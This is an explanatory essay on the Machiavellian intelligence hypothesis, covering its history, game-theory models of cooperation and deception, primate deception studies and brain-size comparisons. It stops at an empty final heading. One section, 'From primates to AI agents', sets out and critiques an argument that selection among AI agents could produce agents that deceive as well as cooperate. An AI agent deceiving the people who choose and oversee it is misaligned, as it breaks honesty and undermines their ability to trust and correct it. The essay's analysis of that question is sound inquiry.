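# Machiavellian intelligence and the coevolution of deception with cooperation

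## The hypothesis, its history and the question it raises about AI agents

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that intelligence evolved largely through competition in social skill, including deception and its detection. It is a proposed explanation for why monkeys and apes evolved such large brains. Brain tissue uses energy even when the animal isn't doing anything clever, so a bigger brain is a bigger risk. Yet primates have larger brains for their body size than any other animals, and Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, put this first among the facts a theory of brain evolution must explain. Primates also seem cleverer than finding food requires. They may need the extra intelligence to deal with other members of their group, since every monkey has to live among relatives, allies and rivals who are nearly as clever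 as it is.

The hypothesis may also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. People keep some agents and drop others according to how they perform. If competition made primates both cooperative and deceitful, it might do the same to these agents.

### How the idea arose

Before the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence had evolved to deal with physical problems such as getting food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. The primatologist Richard Byrne recalls in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018) that the human version of this view was called "Man the tool maker", and that complex societies were considered a by-product of technical skill. In 1953, however, Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the manoeuvring of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence in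 general. Alison Jolly went further in 1966, proposing that complex social life came first and produced intelligence. The lemurs Jolly studied lived in busy social groups but seemed inept with objects, which was odd if technical intelligence had to develop before society.

The psychologist Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, made the fullest early case for the hypothesis, and noted in a postscript that Jolly had anticipated parts of it. Humphrey started from the premise that evolution does not maintain abilities an animal has no use for. Apes in laboratories solve reasoning problems that seem to have no equivalent in their foraging. Humphrey watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw that they had plentiful food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play.

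Humphrey thought tool use, such as chimpanzees fishing for termites with probes, tested knowledge more than reasoning, which counts against it as the answer. The researcher Geza Teleki tried termite fishing and could not work out in advance which probe to choose or how to twist it. He learned by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. A good tradition like this can even substitute for individual cleverness, because the young need only imitate.

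But a tradition needs a community in which the young spend years alongside the old, and such a community contains individuals who want the same food and mates. Each gains from keeping the group intact and from outmanoeuvring others within it. Humphrey argued that memorised technique is not enough here because the other animal reacts, so a schemer has to think through its possible replies, as a chess player does. If outwitting neighbours raises fitness, that ability spreads, and the next generation has cleverer neighbours to outwit. Humphrey called this a ratchet. Biologists would now call it an arms race, in which each improvement on one side selects for an improvement on the other. Humphrey expected it to stop when settling social disputes took more time than the animals could spare.

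Humphrey's account of social life included sympathy as well as exploitation. He thought the chess comparison failed in one respect, because social animals partly adopt one another's goals, a tendency he called sympathy and regarded as probably adaptive in itself. He also acknowledged that his thesis was difficult to test. It required more socially complex species to be more intelligent, but wolves and orangutans seemed to be exceptions, since wolves are very social but not obviously clever enough, and orangutans are clever but not very social. There was also no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence.

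Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) described power struggles among the chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands and quoted Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote *The Prince*, to explain the logic of their alliances. Byrne and Andrew Whiten then used Machiavelli's name in the title of *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a collection that reprinted the papers by Jolly, Humphrey, and Chance and Mead alongside newer work on alliances, deception and what monkeys know about one another's relationships.

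The book made the idea famous but gave no single clear definition of it. Whiten and Byrne (1997) admitted this in *Machiavellian intelligence*, the opening chapter of a second volume, and added that vagueness may have helped the idea's popularity. They called the label "a banner for a cluster of hypotheses". Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, list three claims that Whiten and Byrne had found in Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have evolved mental adaptations for handling them, that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and that it selects for better social cognition in particular.

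These claims call for different evidence. If social life sharpened only social cognition, apes' skill with tools needs another explanation. If it raised general intelligence, the tool use fits, but it is very hard to show that social life was the original cause. Byrne raises this difficulty and also asks whether social life has to be the main driver of intelligence or only one of several. One clear exception would refute the first version of the hypothesis, but exceptions would prove little against the second. By 2018 Byrne no longer thought the hypothesis could fully explain differences in animal intelligence, partly because the difference in intelligence between monkeys and apes does not match differences in their social lives. He did not think anyone had shown the social challenge to be unimportant.

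### A narrow reading and a broad one

"Machiavellian intelligence" refers to two quite different ideas. The narrow one is that intelligence evolved for deceiving and exploiting others, and for avoiding being deceived and exploited. In the broad version, it evolved for social life in general, including cooperation.

Dunbar and Shultz read the hypothesis narrowly, as one about primates competing to steal food and mates, with tactical deception as its defining criterion. Tactical deception is normal behaviour used in a context where another individual is likely to misread it, to the user's advantage. A standard example is a young monkey that screams as if under attack so that its mother drives a rival away from food.

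Byrne insists on a broad reading of the hypothesis. Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, generous and cooperative for as long as it benefited them, and Byrne counts friendship, reconciliation, coalitions and support for kin as Machiavellian intelligence just as much as deceit. Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. When two monkeys with a valuable friendship quarrel, one of them soon makes friendly overtures and usually repairs the friendship. A monkey whose relative has been attacked may go after a lower-ranking relative of the attacker, which requires some knowledge of who is related to whom. Byrne groups these cases together because the ultimate benefit goes to the individual or its kin, whether or not the means are kind. He therefore separates the hypothesis from Machiavellianism in personality psychology, a trait of people who can set aside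 ordinary morality and emotion to manipulate others.

In *Communication as a Fundamental Part of Machiavellian Intelligence*, Lucas, Gentry and colleagues define Machiavellian intelligence as the capacity to alter the behaviour of others to one's own advantage. This definition falls between the two readings and covers both lying and grooming that wins an ally.

Hopper and colleagues call the narrow reading a common misconception. They trace it to the psychologists' use of the word "Machiavellian" and to the prominence of Byrne and Whiten's early work on deception in baboons. The misreading is partly understandable, because in 1988 Byrne and Whiten themselves called deception "a particularly sensitive yardstick" for the depth of a species' Machiavellian intelligence.

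Other researchers objected to the name itself. According to an essay in The Montreal Review, de Waal was uncomfortable applying it to chimpanzees, because a male who waits for the right moment to make peace with a rival is using a great deal of intelligence but is not Machiavellian in the usual sense. Shirley Strum, Deborah Forster and Edwin Hutchins raised a similar objection in *Why Machiavellian intelligence may not be Machiavellian* (1997), using data on baboon consortships, the temporary pairings of a male with a fertile female. In their view, primate societies combine competition with cooperation and aggression with reconciliation, and much of what the animals do can't be classed as one or the other.

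The complaint seems fair as far as the word "Machiavellian" goes, and some researchers now write "social intelligence" instead. Byrne can accept nearly all of it, since his list already included peacemaking. He replies that the milder term also has a drawback, because it makes the selfish benefit easy to forget. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the social skill that selection favored was skill in deceiving.

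Dunbar and Shultz raise a more damaging objection to the narrow reading. If group life mainly means being exploited, animals have little reason to join a close-knit group, and those looking for victims could find plenty in a loose herd. Hoofed animals gather in large numbers on good pasture, yet they have neither the scheming nor the large brains that the narrow reading predicts. Exploitation also tends to break groups apart, so something else must be holding primate groups together. The broad reading avoids most of this objection because it includes the alliances and repaired friendships that make a group worth staying in, but it does not explain why the group formed.

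### Neighbouring hypotheses

Dunbar and Shultz prefer the social brain hypothesis, the broader claim that the demands of living in bonded social groups drove the growth of primate brains. They see a primate group as a cooperative solution to an ecological problem, above all predation, and argue that keeping the group coordinated and cohesive requires a large brain. Deception may flourish in such a group, but as a consequence of group living.

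The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that natural selection favored large brains because they let animals learn from one another, chiefly by imitation. The Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, which Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, holds that competition may explain the minds of other primates, but that human minds developed through collaboration, communication and teaching. Dunbar and Shultz reply that monkeys and apes live in cooperative groups too.

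### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of the mixture of help and cheating in all these accounts. For example, two monkeys can each groom the other or refuse. A monkey that grooms loses 1 unit and gives its partner 3. The table shows what one monkey gets.

| | Partner grooms | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Monkey grooms** | 2 | −1 |
| **Monkey refuses** | 3 | 0 |

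Whatever the partner does, refusing pays 1 unit more. Yet two monkeys that both refuse get nothing, when they could have had 2 each.

This becomes a model of evolution if the payoffs determine fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants compared with other types. If monkeys meet at random and only once, and a share *x* of them are groomers, then groomers average 3*x* − 1 and refusers average 3*x*. Refusers are 1 unit ahead at every value of *x*, so they take over. A population of only refusers is stable, meaning that it returns to all refusers after a few individuals of another type enter, because a lone groomer gets −1 while the refusers around it get about 0.

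Repeated meetings change the result, because they make room for conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who have cooperated or seem likely to. A simple conditional cooperator grooms at the first meeting and from then on copies whatever its partner did last time. Over ten meetings, two such monkeys earn 20 each. Against a constant refuser the conditional cooperator loses 1 unit at the first meeting and nothing after that, while the refuser gains 3 once. If *x* is now the share of conditional cooperators, they average 21*x* − 1 and refusers still average 3*x*. The cooperators do better as soon as *x* passes 1/18, or about 6%. Below that share the population slides back to universal refusal; above it, cooperation takes over and a few newly arrived refusers cannot undo it. (Monkeys that groom everybody are another matter. Among conditional cooperators they earn exactly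 as much as everyone else, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting upwards, and they are easy prey for refusers.)

In both versions the population ends up all of one kind. Mixtures can last under negative frequency dependence, where a strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common. For example, some capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls that scatter their companions and leave food unguarded, a trick that works only while most alarms are genuine. Suppose that honest callers get a benefit of 2 whatever the mixture, and that deceivers get 3 minus ten times their share of the population, because listeners grow warier as false calls multiply. At a share of 5%, deceivers get 2.5 and spread. At 20%, they get 1 and decline. The population settles at 10% deceivers and returns there after a small disturbance. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a stable population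 can include deceivers indefinitely.

Conditional cooperation also gives a deceiver something to imitate, because an animal that helps those who seem likely to return the favour will sometimes help one that won't. This makes cheater detection useful, meaning any ability to recognise those who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return.

### From primates to AI agents

The argument that carries all this over to AI can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

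1. Among primates, social competition selected for intelligence.
2. Deception and its detection were a large part of that competition.
3. Cooperation and deception grew together, each creating openings for the other.
4. AI agents will be under similar selection.
5. So selection will yield AI agents that both cooperate and deceive.

In premise 4, selection among AI agents means that some AI systems or agent strategies are copied, bought, run or built upon more than others because of how they behave. Agents need not reproduce as animals do, since the models above require only types that differ in behaviour and become more or less common as a result.

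Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 is false if diet or some other ecological demand drove the evolution of the primate brain. Premise 1 could be true and premise 2 false if the skills that mattered were mostly keeping allies and making peace. Premise 3 would fail if cooperation spread mainly where something suppressed deception, so that one increased as the other declined. Premise 4 is about companies, users and software, so facts about baboons cannot establish it. People choose which agents to keep, and they may reward honesty in ways that baboon troops do not.

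The ambiguity of "Machiavellian intelligence" makes the argument look stronger than it is. The broad reading makes premise 1 easier to believe but doesn't support premise 2, since a species could satisfy it through grooming and reconciliation with very little deception. The narrow reading supplies premise 2 directly but leaves premise 1 open to Dunbar and Shultz's question about why anyone would stay in the group. Someone who defends premise 1 on the broad reading and then takes premise 2 from the narrow one is using the term in two different senses.

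Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not establish how often agents deceive. It would hold whether they deceived in one of every ten thousand dealings or in half of them.

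## Deception observed in monkeys and apes

Observers must agree on which behaviour counts as deception before they can judge how large a part it plays in primate social life. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) used a definition they had published three years earlier, after watching baboons. An act counts as tactical deception if it belongs to the animal's normal repertoire, another individual is likely to misread it to the animal's advantage, the animal uses it deceptively much less often than honestly, and the victim is an individual the animal knows.

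### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Their best-known example is a young male chacma baboon who attacked a juvenile. The juvenile's screams brought an adult male and several others running over a hill, calling aggressively. The attacker stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have noticed a predator or another troop. The newcomers stopped and looked the same way, and never attacked him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found no predator or other troop. This case fits the definition well because staring into the distance is normally honest, the others misread it, and the young male escaped punishment.

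Whiten and Byrne added the word "tactical" to "deception" to exclude cases such as camouflage. A moth that looks like bark misleads other animals to its own advantage, but it looks like bark all the time, so there is no honest version of the act for it to misuse. They also wanted to exclude fixed behaviour, such as when animals of one sex routinely imitate the other.

Concealment is harder to classify. Dian Fossey watched a gorilla who was walking in line with her group along a trail notice a partly hidden clump of edible vine. The gorilla sat down and groomed herself, without looking at the animals behind her, until they had all passed. Then she climbed up and took the vine. Self-grooming is the normal act in this case, and the other gorillas presumably took it for ordinary grooming. But geladas, relatives of baboons, sometimes hide a mating from the dominant male by leaving out the loud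 calls that usually follow it. Silence is hardly an act from the repertoire, so the definition fits only loosely. Whiten and Byrne include such cases anyway, because the dominant male is left unaware of the mating.

Other cases may not involve a mistake. Female baboons often groom a mother when they want to touch her infant. Stuart Altmann, who supplied this example, doubted that experienced mothers were fooled. It could be a fair trade, since the mother gets a thorough grooming and the visitor gets access to the infant.

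Byrne and Whiten later loosened the definition in their larger catalogue of records, so that the act no longer had to be rare or the victim familiar. McNally and Jackson (2013) quote this version in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. It is easier to apply to species whose members the observer cannot tell apart, but it also lets in more cases.

### Deception without mind-reading

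None of this deception requires the animal to think about what others believe. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three levels of tactical deception. At level 1, the animal may only have learned that an act brings a benefit. At level 1.5, it also understands what others can see. At level 2, it is trying to manipulate what another animal knows.

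The baboon staring across the valley could be at any of these levels. He might have wanted the others to believe there was a predator. Or he might have stared into the distance by chance during an earlier chase, found that the chase ended, and done it again. The sociologist John Baldwin proposed the second kind of explanation in a commentary printed with Whiten and Byrne's article. He argued that ordinary reward and punishment could produce every type of deception they described, and that they had not seriously considered this possibility.

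Whiten and Byrne responded by looking for behaviour that follows the other animal's viewpoint as both animals move. Frans de Waal saw a male chimpanzee called Luit interrupt his courtship of a female when the top-ranking male, Nikkie, stood up. Luit sat with his back to Nikkie, looked back and forth between Nikkie and his own erection, and turned round only when the erection had disappeared. A simple habit of covering up would not explain the checking. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was still not persuaded by cases of hiding. He wrote that an animal could understand lines of sight in purely physical terms, in which case keeping out of a rival's view would take no more thought about minds than staying downwind of prey.

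Overduin-de Vries and colleagues tested one form of hiding directly. They put screens in the outdoor enclosures of two groups of rhesus macaques and two groups of long-tailed macaques, and recorded where females mated with males other than the top-ranking one. Monkeys that understood what the top-ranking male could see might be expected to mate behind the screens. Only 14 of 965 sexual interactions took place near a screen, 6 on the hidden side and 8 in his view. The rhesus macaques instead moved further away from him than usual. Distance partly hides a mating, but a monkey could learn to keep its distance just from being attacked less often, so this was level 1 at most. Macaques may still be able to take another's viewpoint and simply have had no use for the screens.

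### Collecting the records

Whiten and Byrne suspected that many primatologists had seen deception but not published it because each had only a few anecdotes. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, chosen mainly from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society, and asked for observations that matched their definition. They kept all 75 records submitted as possible cases, including some they doubted, and sorted them into 13 types, ranging from hiding an object to redirecting an attacker towards a bystander. The table shows the spread across primate groups.

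| Primate group | Researchers contacted | Types of deception reported, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Baboons, macaques and their close relatives | 59 | 13 |
| Chimpanzees | 12 | 9 |
| Gorillas | 10 | 2 |
| Capuchins, howlers and their relatives | 3 | 2 |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 7 | 0 |
| Lemurs and their relatives | 7 | 0 |
| Colobus and other leaf-eating monkeys | 6 | 0 |
| Gibbons | 5 | 0 |
| Orangutans | 2 | 0 |

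About half of the questionnaires went to people who studied baboons, macaques and similar monkeys, so these monkeys unsurprisingly produced the most variety. The contrast between chimpanzees and gorillas is more interesting because similar numbers of researchers studied each. Whiten and Byrne thought chimpanzees might be socially cleverer, but they offered two other explanations. Gorillas live in small, stable families where a cheat has few opportunities, while chimpanzee parties keep changing. Also, all the chimpanzee records came from animals that were captive or fed by people, which observers could watch closely for long periods.

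Byrne and Whiten later extended the catalogue and adjusted for how much each group had been studied. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), they reported that baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records of deception, while lemurs and their relatives had none. Most of the records in which the deceiver seemed to need an idea of another animal's intentions came from great apes.

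### How much anecdotes can prove

The psychologist Irwin Bernstein, another commentator on Whiten and Byrne, objected to the whole method: "The plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data.'" He compared it to asking the public for dreams about someone who then had an accident. Plenty of people would reply, but their replies would prove nothing, because nobody reports the dreams that no accident followed. Primatologists likewise remember the day a baboon groomed a male and then stole his meat, but forget the many days when she groomed him and nothing happened.

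Whiten and Byrne had raised this problem themselves. They agreed that no single observation could settle whether a species deceives, and proposed that observers also record how often the same act occurs innocently. If the female grooms that male in only one minute out of a thousand, chance is a poor explanation for her doing so just when he has meat. Few observers had such figures, but some had seen the same behavior many times. Yukimaru Sugiyama reported that more than 50 times in 27 years he had seen a Japanese macaque turn on a bystander when a superior threatened it. When a chimpanzee called Figan led his companions away from a supply of bananas and came back alone, Jane Goodall at first thought it was a coincidence, but he did it repeatedly.

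Repetition makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not show what the animal understood, since Baldwin's learning explanation also predicts that an animal will repeat a trick that works. The catalogue is fairly good evidence that monkeys and apes sometimes deceive one another. It is much weaker evidence about how much of their social life consists of deception, because nobody counted the honest dealings needed to calculate a rate.

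### Deception and the size of the neocortex

Byrne and Nadia Corp nevertheless used the catalogue to compare 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004). The neocortex is the outer part of the mammalian brain and accounts for most of the extra size of monkey and ape brains. If social manipulation drove its growth, species with more neocortex should deceive more. Byrne and Corp's paper, *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), reports that, after they controlled for observer effort, neocortex volume predicted the rate of deception well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

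Controlling for observation effort matters because a species that people have watched for 50,000 hours will have more recorded tricks than one they have watched for 500. Shared ancestry can also cause errors. Two closely related baboon species may both have large brains and deceive because their common ancestor did, so counting them as independent cases would exaggerate the pattern. *Primate encephalization* (Lefebvre, 2012) includes Byrne and Corp's result in a review limited to studies that correct for shared ancestry.

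Neither correction accounts for the observers' expectations. People who study chimpanzees may be more ready to describe an odd act as deception than people who study lemurs, and chimpanzees have the larger neocortex. Whiten and Byrne wondered in 1988 whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness. If so, more observation would not remove the bias, because it lies in how people describe what they see.

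The correlation that Byrne and Corp found also depends on what else the analysis includes. McNally and Jackson analysed 24 species, adding more recent reports of deception and including the number of cooperative behaviours each species shows. Neocortex size then had no significant effect, whether they measured it by volume or relative to the rest of the brain. However, their estimates were imprecise. For free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of relative neocortex size was still positive, at about 1.3 times its standard error, so they could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The correlation may be genuine, but it is too uncertain to support much of the argument.

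Byrne explained in *Monkeying around* (2004), a University of St Andrews press statement about the study, that a successful deceiver has to learn quickly in social situations and take account of many individuals, their relatives and their past quarrels. On Byrne's view, which did not depend on mind-reading, the neocortex limits how fast an animal learns such things, and deception is one visible result.

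### What chimpanzees know about their rivals

Experimenters, unlike field observers, can vary what a rival sees while keeping everything else the same. Early results were discouraging. Guy Woodruff and David Premack gave chimpanzees the chance to mislead a human who would otherwise keep the food, but the animals learned to do it only after many dozens of trials. As late as 1997, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood the mental states of others.

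In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues changed researchers' views on whether chimpanzees understand what others can see, with five studies in which chimpanzees competed for food. Tomasello (2022) describes the design in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, and each could look into it under a partly raised door. The experimenters placed two pieces of food in the middle room, one in the open and one on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant could not see it, and then let both animals in. A dominant takes all the food it can see, so a subordinate that understood what its rival could see should have gone for the piece behind the barrier.

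The subordinates went for the piece behind the barrier much more often than the piece in the open. They did so as much in early trials as in later ones, so they had not learned to do it during the experiment. They might still have been reacting to the dominant's movements, for example by avoiding whichever piece it walked towards. Hare and colleagues therefore gave the subordinate a head start and made it choose before they released the dominant. In a further control, they closed the dominant's door so that the subordinate could not see its rival when choosing. The preference persisted in both cases, but disappeared when they replaced the barrier with a transparent one, which rules out a simple liking for food beside a barrier.

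A follow-up tested whether subordinates remembered what a rival had seen. The experimenters hid one piece of food while the dominant was either watching or not. Subordinates went for the food more often if the dominant had not seen it hidden. When the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, the subordinates were again willing to take the food. So they were tracking which rival had seen what, not just avoiding food that a dominant had once been near.

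These experiments are strong evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see and, in a limited sense, what they know. They are weaker evidence of deception, because a subordinate that takes food its rival has not noticed has not misled anyone. Later experiments in which chimpanzees competed with a human for food come closer to showing deception. The chimpanzees approached the food from behind a barrier when it hid them from the human, and they preferred reaching through an opaque tunnel to reaching through a clear one. They also preferred a silent approach to a noisy one when the human was looking elsewhere.

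Researchers still dispute whether apes understand that another individual can hold a false belief. Some apes look in advance towards the place where a mistaken person will search, but Tomasello reports that great apes have consistently failed tests that require them to act on the mistake. If that is right, chimpanzees can exploit a rival's ignorance without understanding that they could give the rival a false belief.

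Chimpanzees also seem better at keeping food hidden than at hiding it. In an experiment by Katja Karg and colleagues, chimpanzees avoided revealing hidden food to a human who would take it away, but they did not move visible food out of that person's sight. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-control was the difficulty, and built a task that did not depend on what the rival could see. Ten chimpanzees at a sanctuary could pull a rope to release food, which ran down a seesaw to one of two places. A dominant chimpanzee could reach only one of these places, and the subject could redirect the food by first pulling a different rope to tip the seesaw.

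The chimpanzees redirected the food in 25.9% of trials in which it was heading for the shared place, and in 9.6% of trials in which it was heading for the private one. The same pattern appeared in the first session, so long practice does not explain it. Self-control did affect how often they redirected the food. Chimpanzees that started next to the seesaw rope tipped the seesaw in 28.4% of trials, compared with only 7.1% when they first had to walk past the rope that released the food. Two of the ten never redirected the food, and overall the chimpanzees left it heading for the shared place about three times out of four.

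The dominant chimpanzee in this task could not reach the food, but it was not misled. Kaufhold and colleagues found planning against a competitor, a skill that a deceiver could use but that is not deception in itself.

### False alarms and the missing defence

The most striking figures on large-scale deception come from a free-ranging band of golden snub-nosed monkeys in China. The 1988 survey had no records for leaf-eating monkeys, the group they belong to, so the blanks in its table may reflect a lack of attention from researchers. For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used ten cameras to film 200 feeding sessions at a site where people put out food. The monkeys give a "chuck" call when they notice a predator or another disturbance, and others often respond by calling, climbing a tree or leaving. In one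 video, an adult female calls from outside the feeding site, the monkeys there scatter, and she goes in and eats.

The researchers analysed 7,772 calls. They attributed 221 to possible threats, 142 to aggression and 3,494 to monkeys answering another call. They classed the remaining 3,915 as deceptive. These calls were most common in winter, in bad weather and at the start of a meal, when competition for food was probably strongest. Females gave them more often than males did.

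Excluding answering calls, 3,915 of 4,278 calls (about 92%) were classified as deceptive. That is surprisingly high for an alarm that others still heed. Fleeing may still be reasonable, since a monkey loses only a few mouthfuls by fleeing a false alarm but could die by ignoring a real one. The classification could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chuck may be a general alert, or a sign of distress in a crowded place, in which case many of these calls are not deceptive. They did not play recorded calls to the monkeys to test whether listeners respond differently to deceptive and genuine alarms.

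Wang and colleagues also looked for counter-deception, which is any behaviour that makes another animal's deception less successful. Sceptical listeners should respond less to the kinds of monkey that give the most false alarms, or less when competition gives callers a motive to lie. But the caller's age and sex made no significant difference, and listeners responded more often when competition was strong. Listeners did flee more readily when some time had passed since the last deceptive call, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. This could be mild distrust after a recent false alarm, or listeners might just have become used to the calls. The researchers concluded that there was no direct evidence of counter-deception.

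This matters because an arms race requires both sides to improve. If listeners do not get better at resisting false alarms, callers do not need to get better at giving them, and monkeys can keep using the same simple call for generations without becoming cleverer. The study covered one band at one artificial food supply and had no playback tests, so it does not rule out an arms race in primates generally. But it shows that frequent deception, even if the classification is right, is not enough to establish one.

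Anecdotes about baboons and chimpanzees describe animals countering deception. In one from Whiten and Byrne's collection, a female baboon groomed a male until he relaxed, then ran off with the antelope he had killed. The next time, he kept a hand on the carcass while she groomed him. She then attacked his favourite female, and when he eventually went to help, she doubled back for the meat. Frans Plooij observed a chimpanzee close a box of bananas and sit down some way off when another arrived. The second chimpanzee left, hid behind a tree until the first reopened the box, and took the fruit. These animals adjusted to each other's tricks within their own lifetimes. An evolutionary arms race would also require such skills to affect how many descendants the animals leave.

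### A small-brained comparison

If flexible deception needs a large brain, small-brained animals should not show it. For *Catch me if you can*, d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) placed boxes baited with chocolate cream near a forest outside Warsaw. Each box had a single tube as both entrance and exit, so a mouse inside could not leave while another was coming in. In 21 of 143 encounters involving black-striped mice, a mouse dodged to the side of the opening. In the clearest cases, it kept still until the pursuer had run past, then escaped through the tube. The mice dodged in 36.4% of encounters with other species, mostly the larger yellow-necked mouse, and in 10.7% of encounters with their own.

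The researchers call this "suggestive of" intentional tactical deception. That seems to credit the mice with too much, because a dodge counted as deceptive even if the mouse only moved out of the way and hid, and the researchers did not vary what the pursuer could see or hear. A frightened mouse might follow a rule as simple as "stand beside the hole, and run when it is clear". Under the looser definition, the behaviour can still count as tactical deception, just as a baboon's well-practised trick does. If so, tactical deception does not need a primate's brain, and a large neocortex could at most help an animal deceive in more situations or keep track of more rivals.

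## Whether social competition explains large primate brains

Researchers can't rerun primate evolution with fewer rivals or a different diet, so most of the evidence on why primates evolved large brains comes from comparing living species. They test whether species with more demanding social lives also have larger brains than their relatives. Much of the answer depends on several choices they have to make before running the test.

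### How the comparisons work

Whole-brain volume is the easiest measure of brain size, because researchers can find it by filling skulls with beads. But the social brain hypothesis is mainly about the neocortex, which researchers have measured in far fewer species. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, had skull volumes for 83 primate species but neocortex volumes for only 52. Some studies use the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain.

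Then there is body size. A gorilla has a larger brain than a marmoset mostly because it is a larger animal. In a sample of 40 primate species, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that body weight alone accounted for 94% of the variation in brain size. Researchers usually deal with this by fitting an equation such as:

log(brain) = *a* + *b* × log(body) + *c* × log(group size) + *d* × (fruit in diet) + error

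They then test whether *c* and *d* differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The size of these numbers matters too. In one of Wartel and colleagues' models, *c* was 0.108 for the number of females in a group. Among species that are otherwise alike, doubling the number of females therefore goes with a brain about 8% larger (2^0.108 ≈ 1.08).

Most recent studies also correct for shared ancestry, using a regression that includes the family tree and assumes that closely related species depart from the general trend in similar ways.

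The hardest problem is that the predictors of brain size are correlated. Larger groups need larger home ranges, and fruit is more scattered than leaves, so a fruit-eating species may also range widely and live in a bigger group. Researchers therefore cannot reliably tell which predictor matters, and adding or dropping one changes the estimate for another. Even a clear result does not show the direction of cause. If fruit-eaters have larger brains, finding fruit may take intelligence, or only a rich diet may provide enough energy for a large brain.

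### Why group size is a poor measure of social life

Most studies use group size to represent social life, mainly because counts exist for so many species. This measure is crude, because several hundred animals that do not recognise one another make fewer demands on each other than a dozen monkeys with allies, rivals and a rank order. Dunbar and Shultz point out that birds and mammals that live in lasting pairs tend to have larger brains than is usual for their order, even though each animal has only one partner to keep track of.

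A species' group size can be uncertain. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) gave the aye-aye, a lemur, a group size of one because it usually forages alone, but noted that it may live in scattered communities of about eight.

Chambers and colleagues added a four-step scale of social cohesion, from solitary species, through pairs and groups that split and rejoin, to species that always live in groups. The scale captures more of social life than group size does, but neither measure separates competition from cooperation. A monkey in a group of forty has more rivals to outwit than one in a group of ten, but it also has more companions to groom and coordinate with. So a correlation between group size and brain size would support the broad reading of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis much more than the narrow one.

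### Diet against group size

Robin Dunbar started the argument with *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), which compared 38 genera and found that those with a higher neocortex ratio lived in larger groups. Extending the trend to humans gave a natural group size of about 150, now called Dunbar's number. The calculation did not correct for shared ancestry. When Wartel and colleagues made that correction and added newer data, the predicted human group size fell to 22, with a margin of error from almost zero to more than 300 million. This weakens Dunbar's number more than it weakens the social brain hypothesis, because a trend across many species can be real and still be useless for predicting a single one.

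Two studies in 2017 challenged the correlation itself. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared 144 species and found that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton compared 99 species and found that brain size was linked to diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or night. They also warned that the results depended on which published dataset of behaviour and ecology they used, even with the same species and statistical method.

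Wartel and colleagues investigated this instability by testing every possible combination of six common predictors. This gave 63 models (2⁶ − 1) for whole-brain size and another 63 for the neocortex, with each predictor appearing in 32 models per set. The table shows how often five of the predictors were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an association that strong less than 5% of the time.

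| Predictor | Whole brain: significant in | Neocortex: significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in diet | 26 of 32 models | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Life span | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

In the same 40 species, a researcher who measured whole brains would usually have concluded that diet mattered and social life did not, while one who measured the neocortex would have concluded the opposite.

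The 2017 result also changed with the choice of data. When Wartel and colleagues kept DeCasien and colleagues' brain data but drew on more sources for diet and group size, fruit was no longer significant. When they kept the original diet and group-size figures but used different brain measurements, group size became significant and diet did not. They wrote that they could have presented support for any of the hypotheses had they wished, and concluded that nobody has good grounds for calling one of them the main explanation.

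That conclusion seems right, but the table does show a pattern. Fruit is associated with the whole brain, and the number of females with the neocortex. Wartel and colleagues advise caution even about this pattern, because researchers have tried so many predictors on the same few brains that some were bound to succeed by luck. The 32 successes are also not independent confirmations, since every model uses the same species.

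### Replies and newer analyses

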